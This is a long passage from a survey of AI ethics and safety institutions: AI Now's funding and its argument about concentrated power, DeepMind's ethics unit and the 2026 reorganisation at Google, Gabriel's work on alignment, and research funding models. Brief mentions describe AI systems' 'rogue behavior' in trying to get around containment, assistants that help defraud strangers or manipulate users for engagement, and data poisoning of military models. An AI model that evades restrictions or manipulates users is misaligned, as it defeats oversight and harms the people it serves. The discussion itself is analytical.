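AI Now became independent of NYU in mid-2022 and has since refused donations from companies. Kak and West became its co-executive directors. Whittaker became president of the messaging service Signal in 2022 and remains the institute's chief adviser. Crawford was no longer actively involved in the institute by June 2024.

Accounts of AI Now's legal form differ because the form changed. After leaving the university, it had no charitable status of its own, and Aspiration, a Californian charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor. A Ford Foundation grant of April 2022 went through Aspiration. A new corporation, AI Now Institute Inc., obtained tax-exempt status in June 2025 (Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc*), but the institute still named Aspiration as its sponsor in October 2025. On its current website, the institute describes itself as a charity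 in its own right.

Holdings' records contain no annual tax return for the new charity, so its donors' disclosures are the best guide to its income. The MacArthur Foundation's *Aspiration* lists one grant. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports another, from Humanity AI, a fund set up by several foundations to support work on AI in the public interest.

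| Award | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Ford Foundation | $170,000 | Core support |
| 2023 and 2024 | Ford Foundation | $575,000 | Core support for work on concentrated power |
| 2025 | MacArthur Foundation | $300,000 | Flexible support as it expanded work on national security |
| November 2025 | Ford Foundation | $1,015,000 | General support and strengthening the institution |
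| May 2026 | Humanity AI | $500,000 | Policy research |
| 2026 | MacArthur Foundation | $2,000,000 | National security and AI |

These grants total about $4.6 million, of which $3.8 million dates from 2025 and 2026. The list is incomplete, as the institute's funders in June 2024 also included the Open Society Foundations, the Mozilla Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Luminate. AI Now says its funding is generally not tied to specific projects and that donors do not influence its findings. However, MacArthur's $2 million grant is at least tied to a subject, and donors can affect an institute's work by funding particular subjects, even if they don't comment on drafts.

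The institute's website lists 21 people, including part-time advisers and fellows. That is far fewer than the founders hoped for in 2017, but the group now includes security engineers, a journalist and specialists on data centres and health care. The institute has become less like a university department and more like a campaign group with its own researchers.

### Concentrated power as the main problem

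AI Now currently argues that developers of advanced AI systems need huge amounts of computing power and data, as well as a way to reach customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of the world's computing power and also sell AI products. A new company may therefore have to rent computers from a competitor and sell its product through that competitor's online shop. The large companies can profit from its success, and they use their profits to build more data centres, which makes them harder to challenge.

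The institute made this case in its 2023 landscape report, soon after the release of ChatGPT. West said that reform had to begin by "confronting the concentration of power", according to the institute's press summary. According to InfluenceWatch, the report proposed limiting data collection, making stronger use of competition law and requiring companies to show that their products are not doing harm. The institute also doubted that audits were enough. Five years earlier, it had put much of its effort into carefully reviewing one system at a time, which does little about a company that supplies hundreds of them.

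In *Artificial Power*, the landscape report of June 2025, Kate Brennan, Kak and West argue that whether a chatbot is useful matters less than whether the company behind it should have so much unaccountable power. They treat artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, as a promise that helps companies justify enormous spending and resist regulation. Talk of a race with China has a similar effect, because any rule can then be presented as helping a rival. Their remedies include organising workers, opposing mergers and data centres, and writing rules that do not depend on companies' promises.

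Kak applied the same reasoning to social media in August 2026, when Meta agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion over claims that it had designed addictive products that harmed children. In Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement* (2026), Kak called the settlement the least the company could do and wanted rules that address "the root cause of the business model". A fine comes after the harm, and a rich enough company can treat it as a business expense.

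The argument is persuasive about bargaining power, since a school or hospital has little chance of changing the terms on which Microsoft sells it software. The argument is less complete as an account of harm, because small companies can also cause serious harm. Northpointe, which sold the COMPAS scores, was not a large technology company, and breaking up Google would not have helped the defendants in Broward County. The institute's earlier work on public agencies addressed that kind of problem better.

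### Data centres, nurses and military AI

The institute now looks for places where the public has some power over the industry. Data centres are an important one because, unlike software, which a company can release anywhere, they need land, electricity, water and usually a local permit. In April 2026 AI Now published a policy toolkit for state and local governments that want to stop what its title calls "rampant" expansion (AI Now Institute's *Research*). A November 2025 report covered efforts to weaken nuclear safety rules so that reactors could power AI.

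On 19 October 2026 AI Now and the media organisation More Perfect Union held a People's AI Assembly in New York. According to AI Now Institute's *Press*, the speakers included Khan, the writers Naomi Klein and Arundhati Roy, and the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who supported a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres. The 2016 symposium had begun with a closed session for experts before opening to the public, but ten years later the institute was helping to organise a political movement.

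Local resistance has limits as a strategy. A town that refuses a data centre avoids the noise and the pressure on its electricity supply, but the company may build in the next county. Refusals slow the industry only when they are common, and data centres are then likely to go to places that are poorer or have weaker rules.

The health care work continues the institute's older work on labour. Katie Wells, a senior fellow, studies apps through which hospitals hire nurses for single shifts, much as Uber assigns drivers to passengers. The nurses usually work as independent contractors, so they lack many of an employee's protections. An app can also make them compete for a shift by offering to work for less. Wells and a colleague interviewed 29 nurses and nursing assistants for a first report in 2024, and AI Now published a second part in April 2026. Wells testified to a House subcommittee on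 worker protection that June (AI Now Institute's *Policy Brief*). The interviews are too few to show how common the problems are, but they reveal risks that a hospital's staffing figures would not, such as a nurse arriving on an unfamiliar ward with almost no introduction.

In 2024 the institute argued that armed forces should not build military AI on commercial models. Companies train these models on large datasets that include personal information, and an enemy might extract some of it or plant false material in the data. The models are hard to test for every situation in a war. They can also give plausible but wrong answers, and a mistake in choosing a target may kill someone. In July 2026 the institute published a report arguing that AI agents used to defend computer systems can increase the risk of attack.

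### Critics who expect more from AI

People who worry about catastrophic risk think AI Now overlooks the worst danger. A government laboratory or a cooperative could build the kind of machine Bostrom feared just as easily as a monopoly could. Breaking up the largest companies would not make such a machine easier to control, and it might add to the competition that Dafoe, in his agenda for GovAI, treats as a cause of risk. Five equal rivals may feel unable to slow down in the way a single leading developer can.

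AI Now's work partly answers this argument. The largest companies already compete fiercely, so concentration has not produced the caution that the argument predicts. A company with no serious rivals would also be harder for any government to control. Neither point shows that a more competitive market would be safer, however, and the institute has said much less about how to control a very capable machine than about how to control the company that owns it. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, rejects claims of human extinction as unsubstantiated.

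The two sides also interpret the same events differently. When The New York Times examined AI systems' "rogue behavior" in October 2026, the institute's researcher Boyan Milanov blamed companies for failing to follow standard security practice. Safety researchers can agree with this criticism and still be alarmed, because ordinary security assumes that the software being contained will not try to get around its restrictions.

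Other critics think the institute underrates the technology. It has often presented general intelligence as a marketing story, and in November 2024 it published a report on the industry's search for a working source of revenue. Two years later AI had produced most of a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies were mainly selling hype. A policy that expects AI to disappoint could leave governments unprepared if machines take over much of skilled work. But the case against concentrated power does not depend on AI disappointing, and if anything it becomes stronger as AI improves, because the few companies that own the best systems then control something more valuable.

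## DeepMind Ethics and Society

DeepMind Ethics and Society was a research unit that the AI company DeepMind opened in London in October 2017 to study how AI affects people and how engineers could take ethics into account. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, so the unit's researchers worked for one of the companies that the AI Now Institute came to treat as the main problem. The unit lost its separate identity within a few years, but several of its researchers stayed at DeepMind and produced their best-known work there.

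### The ethics board promised in 2014

DeepMind's founders wanted limits on Google's power over their work before they agreed to sell. Google promised them an ethics board and, according to *TIME*, also promised that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. 9to5Google, drawing on an article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, reports that the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It gave the board sole control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind might build.

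This was a remarkable concession on paper, because the board could have kept the company's most valuable product from its owner. But the power applied only to a machine that did not exist, and outsiders could not tell whether the board did anything else. It first met in early 2016, two years after the sale, and its members and the subjects they discussed were still secret when the ethics unit opened, according to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017). The board had good reason to keep its minutes private if it was reviewing unreleased research, but much less reason to hide who its members were.

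The founders also spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would make DeepMind more independent. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks.

### The Royal Free case

DeepMind's first serious ethical controversy involved hospital records. In 2015 it agreed with the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) trust that runs three London hospitals, to develop an app called Streams. The app warned doctors and nurses when a blood test suggested acute kidney injury, which can kill quickly but is often treatable if caught in time. Streams used a standard NHS formula, not machine learning.

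The trust gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, most of whom had no kidney injury. *New Scientist* revealed the extent of the data in April 2016. The trust argued that it could assume patients' consent because the app was for their direct care, just as a doctor can send a blood sample to a laboratory without asking again. But DeepMind had used the records to test the app before any doctor used it to treat patients.

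On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the law. It had not told patients enough about how their records would be used, and they would not reasonably have expected that use. The Commissioner was also not satisfied that testing the app required so many records. She required the trust to sign an undertaking to correct the problems and commission an audit, but did not fine it or order it to stop using Streams.

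The Verge's *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics* (2017) blamed the company for failing to inform patients. Legally, that duty belonged to the trust, which controlled the data, while DeepMind processed the data on its behalf. DeepMind still accepted some responsibility and admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient records. A patient later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people, but the English courts rejected the claim, partly because the patients' circumstances differed too much for a single case.

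In 2016, DeepMind had also appointed a panel of outsiders to review its health work. Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder who led that work, said in remarks reproduced by the Oxford Martin School that the reviewers would have no contract or pay and would be "free to speak publicly about what we're doing". They published two annual reports and warned in the second that DeepMind might gain too much power over the hospitals that depended on it.

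The panel was much more open than the ethics board, and its members could criticise DeepMind freely, but its existence depended on how Google organised its business. In November 2018 Google announced that its new health division would take over Streams, and the panel ended. According to Futurism, the hospitals and DeepMind's own staff had little notice.

### The launch in October 2017

DeepMind announced the ethics unit on 3 October 2017, three months after the regulator's finding. The company had been preparing the unit for 18 months, according to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017). Planning therefore began around April 2016, when the records first became a public issue but long before the regulator reached a conclusion. Some reports, including SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017), treated the unit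 as a response.

Verity Harding and Sean Legassick led the unit. Harding had advised Nick Clegg when he was Britain's deputy prime minister and then worked on policy for Google and DeepMind. Legassick had been a policy adviser to DeepMind. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote that the unit aimed to show engineers how to act ethically in their work and to help society "anticipate and direct the impact of AI". They cited Julia Angwin's study of the COMPAS risk scores and the work of AI Now's co-founder Kate Crawford as examples of research they admired.

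The unit started with eight full-time staff and planned to have about 25 within a year. Six outside fellows advised it without pay:

| Fellow | Background in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher of existential risk at Oxford |
| Diane Coyle | Economist at the University of Manchester |
| Edward Felten | Computer scientist at Princeton and former White House technology adviser |
| Christiana Figueres | Former head of the United Nations climate change secretariat |
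| James Manyika | Head of the research institute of the consultancy McKinsey |
| Jeffrey Sachs | Economist at Columbia University |

The unit's outside advisers were well qualified to discuss unemployment, international agreements and very capable AI. None came from a patients' group or a digital rights organisation, although the case that had embarrassed DeepMind was about patients' rights.

The unit's research had six themes:

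- privacy, transparency and fairness
- economic effects, including inequality
- governance and accountability
- misuse and unintended consequences
- the morality and values of AI systems
- the use of AI on problems such as climate change

The unit's programme was almost as broad as the Leverhulme centre's and likewise covered near-term and long-term concerns. Nine institutions, including the Leverhulme centre and AI Now, agreed to work with the unit, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*.

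### How independent the unit was

DeepMind adopted five principles for the unit. Digital Watch's *DeepMind launches Ethics & Society Unit* lists the first four as social benefit, rigorous research based on evidence, openness, and a diversity of disciplines and people; the fifth was collaboration with the public. Most of these apply to good research anywhere, but the promises about openness mattered more because they were meant to address the suspicion that a company would pay for agreeable findings.

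All the unit's money came from DeepMind, which depended on Google. DeepMind lost about £300 million in 2017, and its revenue came from other companies in Google's parent group, Alphabet. A university centre that loses a donor can look for another, but the unit had no other funder to turn to. The fellows had more freedom because they had other jobs and took no fee, but this probably also left them little time to examine what DeepMind was doing.

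The unit promised to publish its research openly, but DeepMind did not announce that its staff could publish over a manager's objection. The danger of lacking such a right became clear at Google in December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led a separate team on AI ethics, lost her job in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her.

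DeepMind's own researchers published a long list of similar risks a year later, so the company tolerated general criticism of the technology. Criticism of a particular Google product would be a harder test of that tolerance. The publication rules have since become stricter, and in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

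The fellows could advise, but DeepMind did not announce any power for them to stop a project. The Verge reported that the unit's staff would work in parallel with the engineers building products and have no hand in the products themselves. This protected the researchers from commercial deadlines, but it also meant that even an excellent paper on patient consent might not keep another department from signing a bad contract with a hospital.

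DeepMind promised to name the projects it funded, attach no conditions to its grants and disclose any funding when its staff published with outside researchers. TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) also reported the commitment to openness about funding. There seems to be no public list of the amounts, so the best evidence is in the recipients' papers. For example, Kanta Dihal of the Leverhulme centre acknowledged a grant from the unit for her research on stories about AI. AI Now also took money from DeepMind before it began refusing company donations. It is useful for readers to know who the donor was, but more useful to know whether the donor paid for a workshop or for half the staff.

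DeepMind's three outside bodies therefore had different strengths, and none had all of them:

| Body | Were its members public? | Did it publish its views? | Could it stop a project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | No | No | Reportedly, but only for artificial general intelligence |
| Health review panel | Yes | Yes, in annual reports | No |
| Ethics unit's fellows | Yes | Not as a group | No |

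### A citizens' jury and a study of fairness

In 2018 the unit set up a forum with the Royal Society of Arts (RSA), a British charity that works on social policy, to find out what members of the public thought about automated decisions after learning about them.

The RSA began with a YouGov survey of about 2,000 British adults. Only 32% knew that organisations used AI to help make decisions about people, and 9% knew about its use in criminal justice. About 60% opposed that use, but this result is hard to interpret because most respondents had only just heard of it.

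A citizens' jury is meant to solve this problem. The organisers recruit a small group of people from different backgrounds, let them question specialists and give them time to argue before they make recommendations. The RSA brought together fewer than 30 people from England and Wales and asked them when it would be acceptable for an organisation to use an automated decision system. The jurors were mostly concerned about the conditions of use, such as whether someone could get an explanation of a decision and who would be responsible for a mistake, and they did not reject the technology outright. In 2019 the RSA published a guide for organisations that wanted to hold similar discussions.

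A jury this small can't show how common an opinion is, but it can show which arguments matter to people who have thought about a subject. The larger weakness was that no company or public body had agreed to follow the jury's advice. The jurors were also asked about automated decisions in general rather than about DeepMind.

The unit's academic research started with fairness. William Isaac, a political scientist, had already helped show how a predictive policing program could keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods. At DeepMind, he and Silvia Chiappa published *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, which recommends drawing a diagram of causes and effects before choosing a measure of fairness.

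A university that admits fewer women than men might be rejecting women because of their sex, or women might be applying to departments that reject most applicants. The admission figures look the same in both cases. In a causal diagram, one arrow runs directly from sex to admission, and another path runs through the choice of department. The direct path is unfair. The path through department may be fair if women freely prefer those departments, and unfair if schools have steered them away from the others.

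Chiappa and Isaac applied a causal diagram to the dispute over COMPAS. Neither side's measure of fairness could show whether unfair policing had affected the records behind the scores. The diagram makes that question explicit, but to answer it, someone still has to find out what influenced what and decide which influences are acceptable.

### How the unit lost its name

Suleyman had been the founder most closely associated with DeepMind's ethical commitments. DeepMind placed him on leave in August 2019, and a spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that he was "taking time out right now after 10 hectic years". He moved to a policy job at Google that December. The Wall Street Journal later revealed that DeepMind had hired a lawyer to investigate complaints that he bullied staff. He apologised for his management style.

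DeepMind did not formally announce that the ethics unit had closed. By 2020 the unit's researchers usually signed their papers only as DeepMind staff. Harding also left the company and went on to run a project on AI and international politics at Cambridge.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to compete better with rivals. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Fortune, 2023). The ethics researchers now belonged to a division that built Google's main commercial models, which made them less independent of the business but gave their work a more direct use.

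### Gabriel on whose values to follow

Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who had joined the ethics team from Oxford, published its most influential paper in 2020. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* begins by asking what a machine should be aligned with. Gabriel considers six answers:

| The machine follows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Instructions | It may carry them out too literally, as in the story of King Midas |
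| Intentions | A person may intend something harmful |
| Preferences shown by behaviour | People act on false beliefs, and may prefer things that hurt them or others |
| Preferences the person would have if informed and rational | An informed person can still want to harm others |
| The person's interests | What is good for the user may be bad for someone else |
| Values | People disagree about them |

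The third answer is close to the approach of Russell's group at Berkeley, whose assistance games treat a person's behaviour as evidence of what they want. Gabriel did not object to a machine learning in this way, but he argued that even perfect knowledge of what the user wants does not settle what the machine should do, because other people have claims too.

He preferred values, or principles that say what a machine may do for one person at another's expense. An engineer might then think the next step was to find the true moral theory and program it. Gabriel disagreed. Even if someone found such a theory, most people would have no way to be sure of it, and a company that built it into everyone's software would be imposing its beliefs on them. He therefore looked for principles that people could accept as fair while continuing to disagree about morality, and suggested three ways to find them:

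1. People may already agree on some principles for different reasons. A Christian and an atheist can both support a right not to be tortured.
2. People can ask which principles they would choose if they did not know their own position in society. The philosopher John Rawls called this choosing behind a "veil of ignorance".
3. People can vote or deliberate, and a procedure can combine their views.

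Each approach has a weakness. Existing agreement may cover only the easiest cases, people may reject the veil as a way of thinking about justice, and the result of a vote depends on who may vote and how votes are counted. Choosing among the three is itself a moral decision. Gabriel's argument therefore shifts the disagreement to how to make decisions together, a question people have much more experience with.

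The paper also did not settle who would make the choice at a company like Google. The citizens' jury had been a small example of the third method, but nobody had to act on its conclusions.

### Testing the veil of ignorance

Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested the second method in 2023, in five studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group that harvested trees in a computer game, where some players had fields full of trees and others had very few. Participants had to choose between two principles for an AI assistant, helping whoever would produce the most or helping the worst-off player.

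Suppose the assistant could raise a rich player's harvest from 20 trees to 30, or a poor player's from 4 to 8. Helping the rich player adds more trees overall, but helping the poor player leaves the group more equal. Some participants knew which field they had, which gave them a reason to choose the principle that benefited them. Others chose before learning which field they would have.

The people behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst-off player, and they mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice. They were also more likely to stand by that choice after learning their position. This suggests that the method can produce principles people continue to accept, which Gabriel's argument requires. But the stakes were small, and the participants chose between only two options. Outside the experiment, people already know whether they are rich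 or poor and can't choose to forget it.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel and a large group of colleagues, extends the 2020 argument and treats alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it favours any of them too much at the others' expense. It might help a user defraud a stranger, for example, or keep the user talking because that earns the developer money.

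Including the developer mattered because most technical work on alignment had considered only a machine and its user. It also meant that Google's employees had published a standard that a Google product could fail to meet, though they had no power to make Google apply it.

### From social questions to safety tests

The team's work on language models had a clearer practical role. In December 2021, when DeepMind introduced its large language model Gopher, Weidinger and colleagues published a list of 21 risks from such models. Some were familiar from AI ethics, such as discrimination and job losses. Others involved false information, deliberate misuse, leaks of private data, and users who trust a chatbot too much because it seems human.

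In 2023 Weidinger, Isaac and others proposed evaluating AI at three levels: what a model produces on its own, what happens when a person uses it, and how it affects society as a whole. For example, a laboratory test can measure how often a model gives false medical advice, but only a study of users can show how often they believe it, and the effect on public health also depends on how many people use the model. The team reviewed existing tests and found that most covered only the first level.

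### The 2026 reorganisation

On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Pichai without the title of chief executive, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Fortune (2026) reported that staff in London wondered whether Hassabis would keep any real influence and whether power was moving to Google's headquarters in California. Hassabis, who had negotiated the promises of 2014, was the last of DeepMind's founders to have run the company.

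Later that month Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal, drawing on an internal email, reported that Google was moving a team of roughly 90 people who worked on AI responsibility from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) summarises her report. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gives early September as the date of the move.

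The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots on users. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, some members feared losing their independence and their access to the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Without that access, they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to move to research teams staying in DeepMind, but managers refused.

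Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes. It said many of its teams worked on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams together was strengthening "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

Google's earlier reasoning supports the staff. In April 2024 it moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. By that reasoning, distance from the developers should be a disadvantage in 2026. The precedent was also discouraging, because Google's earlier internal ethics reviewers had worked within global affairs. That small team lost its leader and was restructured around the start of 2024, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

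Researchers who share managers with lobbyists may find it harder to report that a product is dangerous, because lobbyists have to defend the company's products. Google could reply, perhaps correctly, that a team in global affairs may have more influence over senior managers, and that the researchers never had a veto inside DeepMind either.

The 2017 unit is best regarded as one of several predecessors of the team that moved. The team had more than ten times the unit's original staff, and Google had brought in people from other departments in 2024. Its tests for biological and chemical weapons go well beyond the unit's early research, though misuse was one of the unit's six themes. Its studies of chatbots' effects on people are closer to what Weidinger and Isaac had proposed. Some people may have worked in both, but Google has not published a list of the team's members.

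### A new institute and an old restriction

On 16 September 2026, within weeks of the transfer, Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for their own and outside researchers to discuss artificial general intelligence (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). Its directors are Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg and Manyika. Manyika was one of the ethics unit's six fellows in 2017 and is now a Google executive. According to the institute, Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme centre wrote one of the first four essays, and Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, both formerly of Russell's centre at Berkeley, wrote another.

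Hassabis's essay proposes an American-led body to test the most advanced models. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but passing the tests could later become a condition of using the models in the United States. Сизов (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ* that the body would eventually keep its tests secret so that companies could not prepare for them. This would be a stronger check than any DeepMind's fellows had, because the testers would not work for the company and could eventually block a release.

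The institute has no such power. Its announcement says that contributors will not always agree, but Legg, a founder of DeepMind, is its editor-in-chief and oversees what it publishes. DeepMind's staff outside the institute have less freedom to speak. In November 2026, researchers bound by non-disclosure agreements asked for permission to discuss the risks of AI in public, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Wilkins (2026) also describes growing frustration among staff in London in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*.

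One employee had already left over a contract that Google signed with the Pentagon in 2026. Writing in Transformer, the former employee said the contract had no restrictions against use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and described trying for months to stop it while "powerful ethicists and institutions" stayed silent. This is only one side's account, but if it describes the contract correctly, Google has abandoned the promise about military use that helped persuade DeepMind's founders to sell.

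## How the funding differed, and what happened when it ran out

The nine main organizations of the first wave had at least six kinds of funding, ranging from an endowment meant to last a century to a company's payroll. The table lists each one's first substantial funding, as far as donors and institutes have disclosed it. GovAI at first shared the Future of Humanity Institute's funding, so its row starts with the first grant it received after leaving Oxford.

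| Body | Source | Sum | Length | Average per year | Who could end the funding | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Elon Musk | $6 million for the 2015 grants | 3 years | $2 million | Musk | Much larger; one donor supplied 99% of revenue in 2025 |
| AI100 | Endowment from Eric and Mary Horvitz | Not published | 100 years | Unknown | Nobody, once Stanford had the capital | Open; third report in November |
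| Leverhulme centre | Leverhulme Trust | £10 million | 10 years | £1 million | The trust | Open, within a larger Cambridge institute |
| Berkeley centre (CHAI) | Open Philanthropy | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1.11 million | Open Philanthropy | Open; a five-year renewal ran to about January |
| Partnership on AI | Gifts from member companies | Not published | No fixed term | Unknown | The companies | Open |
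| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | Five donors | $23.3 million awarded | 5 years | $4.7 million | The donors | Finished in 2022 |
| AI Now | Mostly foundations | About $3.9 million known | About 4 years | About $0.9 million | Each donor, for its own share | Open, as a charity that refuses company money |
| DeepMind Ethics and Society | DeepMind's payroll | Not published | No fixed term | Unknown | DeepMind or Google | Lost its separate identity by about 2020 |
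| GovAI | Open Philanthropy | $2,537,600 | 2 years | $1.27 million | Open Philanthropy | Open; spent $11.9 million in 2025 |

The Leverhulme Trust's grant was £10 million over ten years, or £1 million a year. Ó hÉigeartaigh put the whole grant at just over $15 million in 2015, which is about $1.5 million a year for four universities, or $375,000 each if split equally. Prices in Britain rose by more than a third between 2016 and 2026, so £1 million paid for fewer researchers at the end of the decade than at the start.

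Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years, or $1.11 million a year, to a centre at one university. The grant was smaller than Leverhulme's, but the centre received about three times as much per year as each university would have received from an equal split of the Leverhulme money. Its annual funding was still only 16% of the $7 million that Russell hoped for.

AI100, the Partnership on AI and DeepMind's unit published no founding budget. The AI Now Institute lists its supporters but not how much they gave, so its funding figure comes from the donors' records.

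At £100,000 a year per post, the amount the Leverhulme grant allowed, the 25 staff DeepMind planned for its unit would have cost roughly £2.5 million a year, less than 1% of the company's 2017 loss. DeepMind probably paid better than Cambridge, but the unit was still a small expense.

### How each form of funding limits researchers

An endowment gives researchers the most independence from a donor, but it is the most expensive form of funding. A fund that spends 4% of its value each year needs £25 million to provide £1 million a year, so the Leverhulme Trust would have had to give two and a half times as much as it did to keep its centre going indefinitely. The drawback of this independence is that the people in charge never have to persuade an outsider that their work is still useful.

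A ten-year grant works much like an endowment for the first seven or eight years. The Leverhulme centre could take up research on gender and injustice without having to win another grant of the same size. Toward the end, the staff come under pressure because they need new donors, who have their own subjects in mind.

A renewable grant from one donor can grow when the work goes well, as it did at Berkeley and GovAI. But the researchers know who will judge their next application, so they may start guessing what that donor likes without anyone telling them to, and they may guess wrong. *lukeprog's quick takes*, written by a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, describes a growing number of misconceptions among effective altruists about which AI work it funds and why. A researcher who drops a project because of such a misconception loses some freedom, even if the donor would have funded it.

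In a pooled fund, a grantee that annoys one donor may keep the support of the others. Influence shifts from individual donors to the people who run the pool. At the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, Harvard and MIT helped choose the grantees and received most of the money. Each donor can also expect the others to keep giving after it leaves, which may help explain why nobody put more money into the fund when it ran out.

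Payments from members similarly spread the risk of losing a funder, and the Partnership on AI survived Baidu's departure. But relying on members may make an organization more cautious, as the Partnership was in its paper on facial recognition.

Researchers employed by a company don't have to apply for grants, and they may see systems that outsiders can't. But the company decides who manages them, what they may publish and whether their team exists. DeepMind's unit had no end date, unlike a project on a five-year grant, but the company was able to absorb it without anyone else's agreement.

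A university can also stop work that a donor is willing to pay for. The Future of Humanity Institute still had Open Philanthropy's support when Oxford froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. GovAI and AI Now left their universities, which removed that risk but deprived them of a university's reputation and administrative support.

### Which bodies survived

Seven of the nine bodies still exist. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund ended after giving away its money, and DeepMind absorbed its unit while the company was still growing. Neither ended because a donor suddenly withdrew, and the Future of Humanity Institute did not either.

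When the Berkeley centre's grant reached its planned end, Open Philanthropy roughly doubled it. The Leverhulme centre has announced no replacement for its own grant. AI Now's first MacArthur grant ended in 2021 or early 2022, shortly before the institute left New York University. AI Now later raised more from foundations than it had at the start. The fund's grantees had to find their own donors, and some, such as The Markup, did very well.

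The most sudden loss of money in AI safety followed the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Earlier that year its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed a large sum to effective altruist causes, including AI safety, through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved, but the wider community survived, according to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024). None of the nine bodies had the Future Fund as its main donor. A group that did would have lost its income within a year of getting it, however good its research was.

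The evidence is far too thin to conclude that pooled funds and company payrolls are fragile and the other forms are safe. Most of the forms have only one example, so any pattern of closures would fit them perfectly. Two closures among nine bodies could have happened in 36 combinations, and someone could have thought of a good explanation for most of them.

The donors didn't assign forms of funding at random. Open Philanthropy chose Russell partly for his reputation, which would have helped him raise money elsewhere. AI100 is cheap to run, so it might have lasted without an endowment. The comparison also depends on what counts as survival, since several of DeepMind's ethics researchers continued their work after the unit lost its name.

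### Influence on answers and on questions

Money can bias research by producing more favourable answers or by changing which questions researchers ask. The tobacco industry often changed the questions. Its research council paid for studies of other possible causes of lung disease, including keeping birds as pets. A study of pet birds could be honest and still help the industry, because its author was not studying cigarettes.

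Researchers can look for biased answers by comparing studies of the same question that had different funders. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites such a comparison from nutrition science. Studies fully funded by industry were about seven times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion as those without industry money.

Bosten and Kleinberg did not make that comparison for AI, but they found that 27.65% of 58,687 papers on language processing had at least one author from a company. In 2024, the share was more than a third. These figures measure how common the conflict of interest is, not how often it changes a result, and the main studies of AI ethics and safety have the same limitation.

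### The Grey Hoodie Project

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared the technology industry's support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched the websites and curricula vitae of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for money from 14 large technology companies. They then picked out the professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015. The percentages leave out people whose funding history they could not find.

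| Professors | Had a grant or award from a large technology company | Had any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have company grants than AI professors in general. The study is therefore poor evidence that companies singled out ethics researchers, though it does show that those researchers were not independent of the industry. The 97% figure includes student internships, and at the rate for AI as a whole, only about three fewer people in the ethics group would have had ties to the industry.

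Another 16 professors who wrote on ethics had no known funding history. If none of them had received a company grant, the share with company grants would fall to 39%, and if all had, it would rise to 71%.

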